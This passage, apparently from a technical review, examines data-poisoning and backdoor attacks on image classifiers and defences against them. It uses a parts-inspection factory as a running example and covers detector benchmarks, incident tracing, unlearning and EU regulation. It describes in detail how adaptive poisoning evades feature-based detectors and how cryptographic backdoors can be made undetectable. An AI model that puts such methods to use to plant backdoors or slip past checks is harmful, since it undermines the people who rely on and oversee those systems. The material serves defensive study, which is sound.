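| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
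| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Gradient matching had succeeded 91% of the time in its original paper, also with 1% poison and random cropping but under different settings. The ranking changed with the dataset too. When models were trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%.

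The benchmark left out attacks with wrong labels, so it doesn't show that the factory supplier's relabelled pictures would fail. It also predates Narcissus. But if random cropping already stops most of an attack, the attack's low success rate with a defence in place is weak evidence that the defence works, unless the researchers also report the rate without it.

### Poison with ordinary-looking features

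The developers of SCAn and SPECTRE, two later detectors, claimed to find nearly all poisoned images. Like spectral signatures and activation clustering, both detectors assume that poisoned images have different features from clean ones. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks to make this assumption fail. The attacker controls a small part of the training data but not the training process.

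The attacker adds the trigger to a set of images but relabels only some of them, leaving the rest with their correct labels. At the factory, the supplier might paint the dot on 600 pictures of defective parts, relabel 300 as "sound" and leave the other 300 as "cracked", "dented" and so on. The dot alone then no longer reliably predicts the label "sound", so the network has to combine it with other details of the picture. This keeps the poisoned pictures' features closer to those of ordinary pictures.

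The correctly labelled pictures also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses a weak trigger in training and a stronger one later. Suppose the model normally scores "cracked" 4 points above "sound" on a picture of a cracked part, and a faint dot adds 4 points to "sound". The training pictures then lie near the boundary between the two classes, where small details can decide the label. If a full-strength dot adds 8 points, "sound" scores 4 points above "cracked".

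Qi and colleagues built two versions of the attack for CIFAR-10, each with 150 mislabelled images among the 50,000 training images. In the blended version, the attacker cuts the trigger picture into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each poisoned image, so the poisoned images also differ from one another. Another 150 images contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the patch version, each poisoned image gets one of four small, partly transparent patches, and another 300 images with a patch keep their correct labels. The attacker then activates the backdoor by adding two opaque patches to an image.

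The table shows the share of mislabelled poison that each detector removed, followed by the attack success rate after retraining on the remaining data.

| Detector | BadNets | Ordinary blended trigger | Adaptive blended trigger | Adaptive patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 99.9% | – / 89.0% | – / 76.5% | – / 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% / 1.3% | 53.8% / 58.6% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 10.0% / 93.1% |
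| Activation clustering | 100% / 1.1% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 76.0% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1% / 1.0% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 78.2% | 0% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% / 0.8% | 96.4% / 5.7% | 6.9% / 69.0% | 0% / 94.8% |

Activation clustering and SCAn had already missed the ordinary blended trigger, so their failure against the adaptive one doesn't show that the adaptive trigger was needed to evade them. SPECTRE provides the clearest comparison, because it removed 96% of the ordinary blended poison but only 7% of the adaptive poison.

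The attack needed both the correctly labelled images and the weaker, more varied triggers. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison, and the attack succeeded only 9% of the time after retraining. Without the weaker, more varied triggers, the attack succeeded only 52% of the time even before SPECTRE cleaned the data. Adding more correctly labelled images hid the poison better but made the attack less successful. With 450 of them, SPECTRE detected none of the poison, but the attack succeeded only 57% of the time even with no defence.

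The method also needs a moderate poison rate. With 1,000 mislabelled images, or 2% of the dataset, the trigger was common enough for the network to learn a strong signal, which made the attacks much easier to detect. Even in the main tests, Qi and colleagues could still see some difference between poisoned and clean images when they used their knowledge of which were poisoned to draw the best dividing line. A defender doesn't have that knowledge, though a better detector might find the difference without it. Qi and colleagues tested only detectors that look for separate groups of features, so their results don't apply to methods such as Neural Cleanse, which searches for the trigger itself.

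### What 183 papers measured

The November 2025 review *SoK* covers 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, all but two of which appeared at nine leading conferences on AI and security. The review records how each defence was tested.

More than 73% of the papers used the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. In their conclusion, the researchers go further than in their introduction and write that these papers used *only* those datasets. About 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. The five most common attacks in the papers dated from 2021 or earlier.

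About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). This conflicts with the introduction to *SoK*, which says researchers "almost never" run such tests. But the figures don't show how demanding the tests were. For example, when Meta-Sift's developers disguised the Narcissus attack to get past their method, the disguise stopped the attack from working.

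Many papers also leave out figures that a company would need. Only about 5% report running time. About 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences report clean accuracy. A low attack success rate can mislead without clean accuracy, because a network that labels every part "cracked" would never label a dotted part "sound".

### Sixteen defences on the same data

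The researchers then tested some of the defences themselves. They chose methods with working public code, generally preferred recent ones, and tried to cover different types. Their list contains 16 defences, though they give the number as 15 in some places. Three of these only detect backdoored models, and the researchers tested them separately.

| Part of the test | Choices |
|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-100, ImageNet |
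| Networks | ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16 |
| Attacks | BadNets, blended trigger, WaNet, Narcissus, and AdvDoor, which adds one computed pattern to every image |
| Poison rates | 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% |

Narcissus poisons only the target class, so it can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100 and about 0.1% of ImageNet, which made some combinations impossible. On ImageNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor succeeded less than 2% of the time without a defence, so the ImageNet results cover only the other three attacks.

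The next table gives results at a poison rate of 1%, averaged over attacks and networks. The first row is an unweighted average of the paper's undefended results, which combine several poison rates. Trap and Replace trains a small part of the network to absorb the backdoor, then replaces that part. BadExpert filters incoming images.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, attack success | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | ImageNet, attack success | ImageNet, clean accuracy |
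|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | No result | No result |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |

On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift combined near-zero attack success with useful accuracy. Its average attack success rate was at most 1.4% at every poison rate, and its clean accuracy stayed at about 71%. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, which has smaller images and a tenth as many classes. There, its networks classified only about one in eight clean images correctly, and attacks still succeeded 68% of the time at a poison rate of 20%.

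The paper doesn't explain this reversal. One possible reason is that Meta-Sift only selects images that are probably clean, so the outcome depends on how the tester uses them. Its developers usually selected 1,000 images, which would be ten per class on CIFAR-100 and far too few to train a good network from scratch. If the ImageNet networks began with clean pre-trained weights, they could have stayed accurate after a little training on the selected images without learning the backdoor. The description of the experiments doesn't confirm or rule this out, so the ImageNet result doesn't prove that Meta-Sift works on large datasets.

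PDB and NAD gave the best overall balance between blocking attacks and preserving accuracy on CIFAR-100, though their results varied widely by attack. They cut the success rate of simpler triggers to 1% or less while keeping 60–70% accuracy, but often failed to stop Narcissus. Trap and Replace limited Narcissus to a success rate of about 22%, with 53% accuracy.

Some of the ImageNet attack success rates don't measure a backdoor. NAD's networks classified only 0.1% of images correctly, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. A network that assigns every image to the same class has an attack success rate of 100% if that class is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. This probably explains NAD's average attack success rate of 50%, since the average was also 50% without any poisoned data.

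The spectral signatures defence became less effective as the poison rate increased. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate after this defence rose from 41% at a poison rate of 0.5% to 95% at 20%.

Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN, found BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors in several kinds of network but missed successful Narcissus backdoors.

Results could also change from one run to the next. The researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, using BadNets at a poison rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half. A company would usually run a defence once and, without the trigger, couldn't tell whether attack success was still high after that run.

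### Damage to clean models, and computing costs

A company normally has to apply a defence without knowing whether anyone has poisoned its data. If nobody has, any loss of accuracy brings no benefit in return. Without poison or a defence, the four networks averaged 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100. PDB reduced this to 72%, NAD to 68%, I-BAU to 40% and Meta-Sift to 13%.

Average ImageNet accuracy without a defence was 69%. Of the ten defences with ImageNet results, seven reduced accuracy on unpoisoned data to 31% or less, and three of those reduced it to the level of random guessing. Anti-Backdoor Learning kept 70% accuracy without poison, but its accuracy fell to 0.2% or less at every poison rate above zero.

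These comparisons are approximate because the averages leave out failed runs. BadExpert averaged 79% accuracy on clean ImageNet data, higher than the undefended average, probably because the two averages cover different mixes of networks.

Three defences, including PDB, didn't finish within the ten-hour limit. Some ImageNet runs still failed with a 24-hour limit, and others needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, not counting Neural Cleanse, Unicorn or runs that timed out. Including preparation and repeated runs, the project used a full year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Few research groups could repeat it, but a company with one dataset could test several defences on its own images with much less computing time.

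### How much the default settings matter

The researchers ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look worse than they could be. Most of the original papers gave no method for choosing settings in a new situation, so using the defaults treated all the defences alike. It also avoided unrealistic advantages such as the separate tuning for each attack in NAD's original tests.

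A company can measure clean accuracy and adjust a defence's settings until accuracy recovers. NAD's ImageNet network classified only one picture in a thousand correctly, and no engineer would deploy it after seeing that figure. The result shows that NAD's default settings don't transfer to ImageNet, but it is weak evidence of how NAD would perform with better ones. Milder settings might also let the backdoor survive, which *SoK* doesn't test.

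A defence that keeps accuracy high but leaves the backdoor in place is more dangerous than one that ruins accuracy, because the company gets no warning. BadExpert's networks classified 82% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, while the attacks still succeeded 74% of the time. Tuning on clean accuracy wouldn't fix this, since the accuracy is already good, so the caveat about default settings weakens the evidence about ruined accuracy more than the evidence about surviving backdoors.

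The re-test may also have been too easy because its lowest poison rate was 0.5%, or 500 pictures at the factory. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an attack that succeeds at least 90% of the time with a rate of 0.01% or less, which would be ten pictures or fewer. Their method concentrates on images whose features lie between two classes, where training examples are so sparse that changing a few labels can move the boundary.

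Feng and colleagues' comparison with other attacks needs caution. They report that BadNets requires a poison rate of 7% to succeed 90% of the time, but Qi and colleagues' BadNets attack succeeded 99.9% of the time with a rate of 0.3%. The two groups may have used different triggers or datasets, but such a large gap means 7% isn't a general minimum for BadNets.

### A backdoor planted by the trainer

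Better experiments could resolve some of these disagreements, but there are also theoretical limits on what detectors can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Their attacker is a dishonest firm that trains the model for a customer.

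The firm delivers a classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. For any input x, the key lets the firm quickly compute a slightly different input x′ for which

h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored classifier h̃ from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" excludes programs whose running time becomes impossibly long as the problem grows. Security for encryption is usually defined by the same standard. The proofs cover two kinds of customer.

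The first customer can only send inputs to the model and read the answers. In this case the firm can add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless small details of the input carry a valid signature. The customer can't find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

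The second customer has the complete model and the training data. For this customer, the proof applies only to certain simple learning methods. In one of them, random Fourier features, the program uses random numbers to turn each input into features, then trains a classifier on those features. The firm follows this procedure on the customer's own data but replaces the random numbers with specially chosen ones. Telling the chosen numbers from random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program. A second construction covers networks with one hidden layer of random features. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same can be done with other popular training methods, so their proof doesn't cover networks such as ResNet-18.

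Neither construction uses poisoned images. A labelling contractor or parts supplier can't change the model's code or its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, citing the success of spectral signatures. Qi and colleagues' later results make this less reassuring, although some difference between poisoned and clean features remained in those experiments.

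The result rules out relying on inspection alone when the trainer is untrusted, but a customer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three approaches:

- **Checking the training.** The trainer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed program, and the customer supplies the random numbers or verifies that they are random. This takes much more computation than ordinary training. It also requires an agreed program, so it doesn't suit a customer who hires the trainer for its expertise.
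- **Training further.** The customer continues training the model. This may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it.
- **Adding noise.** The customer adds random noise to each input before classifying it. This can disable the backdoor if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows about the noise can plan for larger changes, and enough noise to stop those might make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

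The factory could also avoid this attacker by training its own model. Even with an outside trainer, a signature hidden in exact pixel values probably wouldn't survive being printed on a metal part and photographed. The attack would be a greater risk where customers upload image files.

### What labels can teach a network

Kaneko (2026), in the October preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, concludes that an attacker cannot get similar secrecy by poisoning data if the rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through labels.

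Suppose an attacker trains a model on labelled examples, some with triggers and some without, and the resulting backdoor fails to respond to 5% of inputs with a trigger and wrongly responds to 2% of those without. Using the backdoor's response to detect triggers would then give an error rate of at most 5%. The poisoned model has therefore learned a close approximation of the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training to get another. If the rule were too hard for any efficient program to learn, the poisoned model couldn't have learned it either.

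Kaneko assumes that the defender has representative examples, already sorted by whether they contain a trigger. The factory lacks these examples, and obtaining them is most of its problem. The proof also requires that the training examples and later test inputs come from the same distribution, and it excludes training inputs that the attacker has optimised against the trigger rule. It therefore seems not to cover Narcissus or the attacks by Qi and colleagues, which use a stronger trigger after training than during it. The experiments used only language models.

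Within those limits, the result gives a company a reason to investigate after an incident. Once the company has enough confirmed examples of a trigger, no cryptographic barrier prevents it from learning the rule and recognising new examples.

### Triggers and ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

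The factory's dataset shows why. It contains 1,000 pictures of parts with a crack-like line and a blue dot, all labelled "sound". The parts may be cracked, with labels changed by the dishonest supplier. Or a workshop may have repaired the cracks, left a faint line and marked each repaired part with blue paint, in which case the labels are correct. The image files and labels could be identical in both cases, so a program given only those files must give the same answer and be wrong in one case. If the parts were repaired and the program removes the dotted pictures, the factory will start scrapping good parts.

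This limit applies to any program that has only the dataset, regardless of computing power or network design. Every practical defence adds an assumption. Spectral signatures assumes that poisoned images have unusual features, Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that the network learns them faster, and Meta-Sift assumes that they are a minority in each class. A clean reference set adds information from outside the suspect data. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, as Qi and colleagues showed for the one about unusual features, but a defence can work well where its assumption holds.

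The factory can also find out which history is true by asking whether anyone repairs cracked parts and marks them with blue paint, and by having an inspector check whether some of the dotted parts are still cracked.

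## Company controls, incident response and regulation, 2022–2026

An inspector can examine the dotted parts only if the factory knows which supplier sent them. Much of what a company can do against poisoning is to keep records of this kind and limit who may change the data. Researchers have rarely tested such controls against an attack. The table covers the classifier's life from buying data to retirement.

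| Stage | Control | Entry route | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying data and models | Record the source of every image and the version of the encoder | All routes, but it blocks none of them | General security practice |
| Storage | Sign each version of the dataset | Insiders or intruders who change files later | General security practice |
| Labelling | Limit and log label changes | Insiders and contractors | General security practice |
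| Labelling | Have a second firm label the same images | Contractors, and anyone else who supplies wrong labels | Related test of human reviewers |
| Customer uploads | Hold new images before training on them | Customers | Measured for Wikipedia edits only |
| Before release | Scan the adapted model and test it with marked parts | All routes, including downloaded models | Scans measured, with mixed results |
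| In use | Screen incoming images and follow up alarms | All routes that lead to a backdoor | Measured in laboratories |
| Retirement | Keep the model, its data and a list of its successors | None, but it helps an investigation | General security practice |

### From the purchase of data to retirement

A digital signature on a dataset shows who approved it and whether anyone has changed it since. It can expose an attack described in *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022), in which someone breaks into a server and alters the data after the company has filtered it but before training starts. Like the hashes for web images, a signature can't reveal poison that was already in the dataset when somebody signed it.

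Limits on label editing make it harder for an insider to poison training data, especially if a second person must approve each change. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and suggest access controls, data validation and checks on the origin and integrity of datasets. They don't estimate how many attacks these measures would stop.

Duplicate labelling can expose poisoning if there are enough false labels. For example, a contractor might label 100,000 pictures and falsely mark 1,000 defective parts with a certain reflection as "sound". The factory pays a second firm to label a random tenth of the pictures without seeing the first firm's answers. About 100 of the false labels fall in this sample. If each firm also makes accidental mistakes on 1% of pictures, they disagree on about 200 others. An inspector reviewing these 300 disagreements,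 a third of which show the same reflection, has a fair chance of noticing the pattern. If the contractor had falsified only 50 labels, about five would be in the sample, and they could easily pass for ordinary errors.

Labeling each image a second time does not protect against poisoned images that are correctly labeled. In a test by Zeng and colleagues, human reviewers caught most wrong labels but missed most of the correctly labeled poisoned images.

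Holding customer uploads before training on them gives the factory time to examine the returned part itself. The closest comparable data comes from Wikipedia, where editors make most of their reversals within a day. A delay works there because many people watch the articles, whereas the factory would have to assign someone to check its queue. The factory could also cap the pictures it accepts from each customer, but a cap of a few hundred would offer little protection, since the Narcissus attack needed only 25 poisoned images on CIFAR-10.

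Before release, the factory can scan the adapted model for backdoors and test likely triggers. An inspector puts paint, tape and stickers on some cracked parts, photographs them and checks whether the model's answer changes to "sound". Thinking of the right mark is the hard part, but if the inspector tries a trigger that works 90% of the time, testing it on three cracked parts would expose it with a probability of 99.9%.

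Even after the factory retires a poisoned model, the fault may persist in the next version if the factory used the old model to label new pictures or fine-tuned its successor from it. With a list of later datasets and models that depend on the retired one, the factory can identify what else to check.

### Two thousand false alarms a day

STRIP and similar defences examine pictures while the classifier is in use. Suppose the company opens a larger plant that photographs 200,000 parts a day, and its detector raises a false alarm on 1% of clean pictures. If five pictures a day show a trigger and the detector catches all five, then

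share of alarms that are real = 5 / (2,000 + 5) ≈ 0.25%

An inspector who spends half a minute on each alarm would need almost 17 hours to check one day's alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0025%, far below the 1% at which Gao and colleagues tested STRIP.

A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With a false-alarm rate of 1% on each, about 20 clean pictures a day would set off both, and the five pictures with triggers would make up a fifth of these shared alarms. In practice, an odd reflection might set off both detectors, and each may miss some triggers.

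Source records can make the alarms more useful without a better detector. Suppose 50 suppliers each send 4,000 parts a day, so each causes about 40 false alarms. A dishonest supplier that also causes five real alarms a day has about 45, which is well within the daily variation. Over 30 days, however, that supplier has about 1,350 alarms instead of the expected 1,200, and chance alone would typically move the total by only about 35. The factory can then investigate that one supplier. Shiny parts might cause more false alarms than dull ones, so the factory should compare each supplier with its own earlier record as well as with the others.

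### From one misread part to the poisoned pictures

Suppose an inspector finds a cracked part with a blue dot that the classifier passed as sound. Responders lack established tools for such a case, but Shan and colleagues designed a method that starts from exactly this evidence. It needs the misread picture, the wrong answer, the model and all of its training data:

1. For each training picture, compute how the parameters of the last layer would change if the network had to give every class the same probability for that picture. This estimates what the network learned from it.
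2. Use k-means to split the pictures into two groups with similar effects.
3. For each group, fine-tune a copy of the network to give equal probabilities on the group while keeping its usual answers on everything else. The copy stands in for a network that never learned from the group.
4. Show each copy the misread picture, and clear a group if the wrong answer has become no less likely without it.
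5. Split the remaining pictures again, and stop when the method can't clear any more.

If F is the original network, F⁻ the copy without a group, x the misread picture and y the wrong answer, step 4 clears the group when

ℓ(F⁻(x), y) ≤ ℓ(F(x), y)

where ℓ is the usual loss. In a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the original loss averaged 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the attacker's class. Without an innocent group the loss fell to 0.02, or 98%, because poison then made up a larger share of what the network had learned. Without the poisoned group it rose to 6.91, or 0.1%.

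Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, eight of them with images, and traced 1,000 errors for each. At least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. On one graphics card, a run took from two minutes for 762 face photographs to about three and a half hours for 2.6 million. At the lowest rates, the factory would find 968 of its supplier's 1,000 pictures and wrongly flag about 16 others. This guess is optimistic because the tested attacks that used mislabelled data poisoned 10% of the dataset, ten times the factory's share.

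The method did much better than detectors designed for use before an attack. With glasses as the trigger, 99.5% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned, compared with 43% for spectral signatures, while an adapted Neural Cleanse found none. Part of this advantage comes from starting with a confirmed misread picture, which shows which behaviour needs explaining. The method cannot be used until someone has found such a picture.

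The method can also help decide whether an error came from poisoning. If the first split clears neither group, the method attributes the error to another cause. In tests, it correctly ruled out poisoning for all of the roughly 2,000 evasion inputs and 500 ordinary mistakes.

Attackers who knew the method could disguise their poison, but doing so usually weakened the attack. Shan and colleagues write that the best countermeasure lowered precision and recall by less than 4%. In their own results, however, precision fell further, from 99.8% to 94.1%, when the attacker added 10,000 extra examples to blur the groups. Those examples also cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 21%.

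Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker might try to frame an innocent supplier, which they call a "false flag", and they want a person to confirm the result before the company accuses anyone. Their method identifies pictures, so naming a culprit depends on source records that nobody could have tampered with. It also assumes that the attacker changed only the data. If the backdoor came with a downloaded encoder, the poisoned pictures aren't in the factory's dataset, so the search can't find them.

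In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) extended tracing to models that several parties train together without pooling their data, aiming to find the dishonest participants.

### Removing the influence of known poison

Once the factory knows which pictures are poisoned, it can use machine unlearning to try to remove their effect without training the model again. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen them. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the idea dates from 2015 and gained importance with privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data.

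In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues gave eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training compute. One test was an availability attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy after ten passes of unlearning.

| Method | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,000 | 1,250 |
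|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Keep training on the other pictures | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which uses a teacher and a student network | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Keep training only the last layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Reverse the training steps for the poisoned pictures | 10% | 10% | 10% |
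| Retrain the whole network | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Ordinary further training recovered most of the lost accuracy, while three of the methods left the network worse than the poison had. The ranking of the methods also depended on the attack. Further training usually failed to undo the targeted gradient-matching attack. Reversing the training steps made that attack less successful on images, but none of the eight methods matched full retraining in both accuracy and removal of the poison. The paper's title is right about complete removal, though some methods removed part of the damage.

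To look for traces that accuracy doesn't show, the researchers added random noise ξ to some training pictures and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed for each picture

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise and g shows how the loss changes with each pixel of the original picture. If the network retained nothing of the noise, these values would average zero. They found traces after every method, although most had done well on a standard test that checks whether the loss on a picture gives away its use in training.

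Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than clean ones do, so undoing the change takes more steps. Poisoned examples may also move the parameters in a direction that clean examples hardly affect. Suppose clean training would give two parameters the values (2, 0), and poisoning changes them to (2, 3). If clean pictures affect only the first parameter, further training on them leaves the second at 3. The researchers found both patterns in simple linear models, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the same happens in a whole network.

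They tested a backdoor only on a language model, not on images. *MUBox* (2025) tested backdoors on images, using 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, and found that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. It too assumed that the company had already identified the poisoned data.

A company will often have only a partial list of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that even full retraining can then fail, because the undetected poison teaches the new network the same trigger. Their method tries to make a network unlearn a trigger using only some of the poisoned examples. It reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% with an earlier method to 1.41%.

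Newer papers haven't overturned the main finding. *Position* (2026), a paper about language models, cites the same experiments as evidence that existing unlearning methods often fail to remove the behaviour induced by poisoning. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearned models were still distinguishable from retrained ones when all the data was clean, so poison can't be the only difficulty.

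Deleting training data can set off an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds poisoned examples together with others that cancel their effect, then asks the company to delete the second group. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack that places a trigger in pictures of two classes, so that the network gets contradictory signals. Unlearning the pictures from one class then leaves the trigger tied to the other. A factory that trains on customer photographs and deletes them on request should therefore repeat its release tests afterwards, as it would after adding data.

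### When to roll back and when to retrain

Rolling back to an earlier version of the model is the quickest response if the factory can date the first poisoned delivery and still has a version trained before then. The older version won't recognise defect types that the factory has since added to the training data, so the factory may need more manual inspection for a while.

Rollback isn't enough if no earlier version is clean, or if the factory needs what the model learned from later data. The factory then has to retrain the model, and it should leave out everything from the compromised source, including pictures that the tracing method didn't flag. In the example above, deleting only the flagged pictures would leave 32 poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues found that the pictures their method missed in the glasses attack had contributed very little to it. But some attacks need only a few dozen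 pictures or fewer, and discarding one supplier's clean photographs is a small loss.

Unlearning is of little use to a factory with 100,000 images, where retraining the model is practical, but it is more useful for an encoder trained on hundreds of millions of images.

If the encoder is backdoored, cleaning the data isn't enough, and the factory must replace the encoder before it trains a new classifier. Cleaning the data also won't help if an insider changed the training code, in which case the factory needs a copy of the code from before the change. In every case, it should test the new model on parts bearing the mark identified in the incident.

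| What the factory has to find out | Record it needs |
|---|---|
| Which training pictures caused the error | The exact misread image and answer, the model and the full training set |
| Who supplied or relabelled them | Source and edit history for each picture |
| Which version to roll back to | Dated models linked to signed datasets |
| Whether it can reproduce the training | Code, settings and the original encoder |
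| What else the poison reached | List of models and labels derived from the poisoned model |

A plant that uses an image classifier to inspect parts has to keep its inspection photographs as well as a copy of the training folder. A cracked part may fail months after the classifier passed it, and the plant needs the exact image to trace the failure.

### Advice from governments

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary. It describes attacks and defences, including the weaknesses of those defences. For example, it notes that cleaning the training data works less well when the poison is sparse and stealthy. It does not recommend how much risk a company should accept.

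Security agencies published more practical advice on 22 May 2025 in the information sheet *AI Data Security*. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lists the other signatories as the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a gradual change in the data that a system receives. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) and other law firms' summaries set out the same risks for companies. The copy on the FBI's IC3 website lists the supply chain as a risk from the planning stage onwards.

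Its recommendations resemble the factory's record-keeping controls. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* summarises ten steps, starting with checking that sources are reliable, protecting data in storage and transport, and signing approved revisions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also recommends encrypting data and tracking where it came from, and says the advice is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) advises companies to update their incident plans and audit existing AI projects.

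CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide. Its ten steps are advisory, but a customer could make any of them binding by writing it into a contract.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes protection against poisoning a legal duty for some systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components. The duty falls on the provider, which is the company that sells a system or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds a system for its own use can also be a provider. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million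 or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The article doesn't prescribe specific defences or set a maximum attack success rate. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to supply these details. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to comply. Following a draft doesn't give them that presumption.

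These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some kinds of biometrics, and in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI that is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, if an outside body has to assess it.

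| Vision system | High-risk under the Act? | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people remotely from camera images, where the law permits it | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Evaluating workers' behaviour from video | Yes, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Reading medical scans, in a device that needs outside assessment | Yes, through product law | 2 August 2028 |
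| Reading traffic signs in a car, as a safety component | Can be, but vehicle law governs the requirements | Not directly |
| Confirming that a face matches the badge its owner presents | Not as remote identification | – |
| Sorting sound metal parts from cracked ones | Usually not | – |

The factory's classifier checks parts before sale and isn't a component of them, so a mistake with serious consequences doesn't by itself make the classifier high-risk. A camera that stops a press when it detects a hand has a safety function and would raise a separate question under machinery law.

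For high-risk systems, the Act also requires automatic event logs, which providers and users must generally keep for at least six months. A company could meet these requirements and still be unable to trace a backdoor, because the logs need not include the misread image and may have been deleted by the time the faulty part is returned, perhaps a year later.
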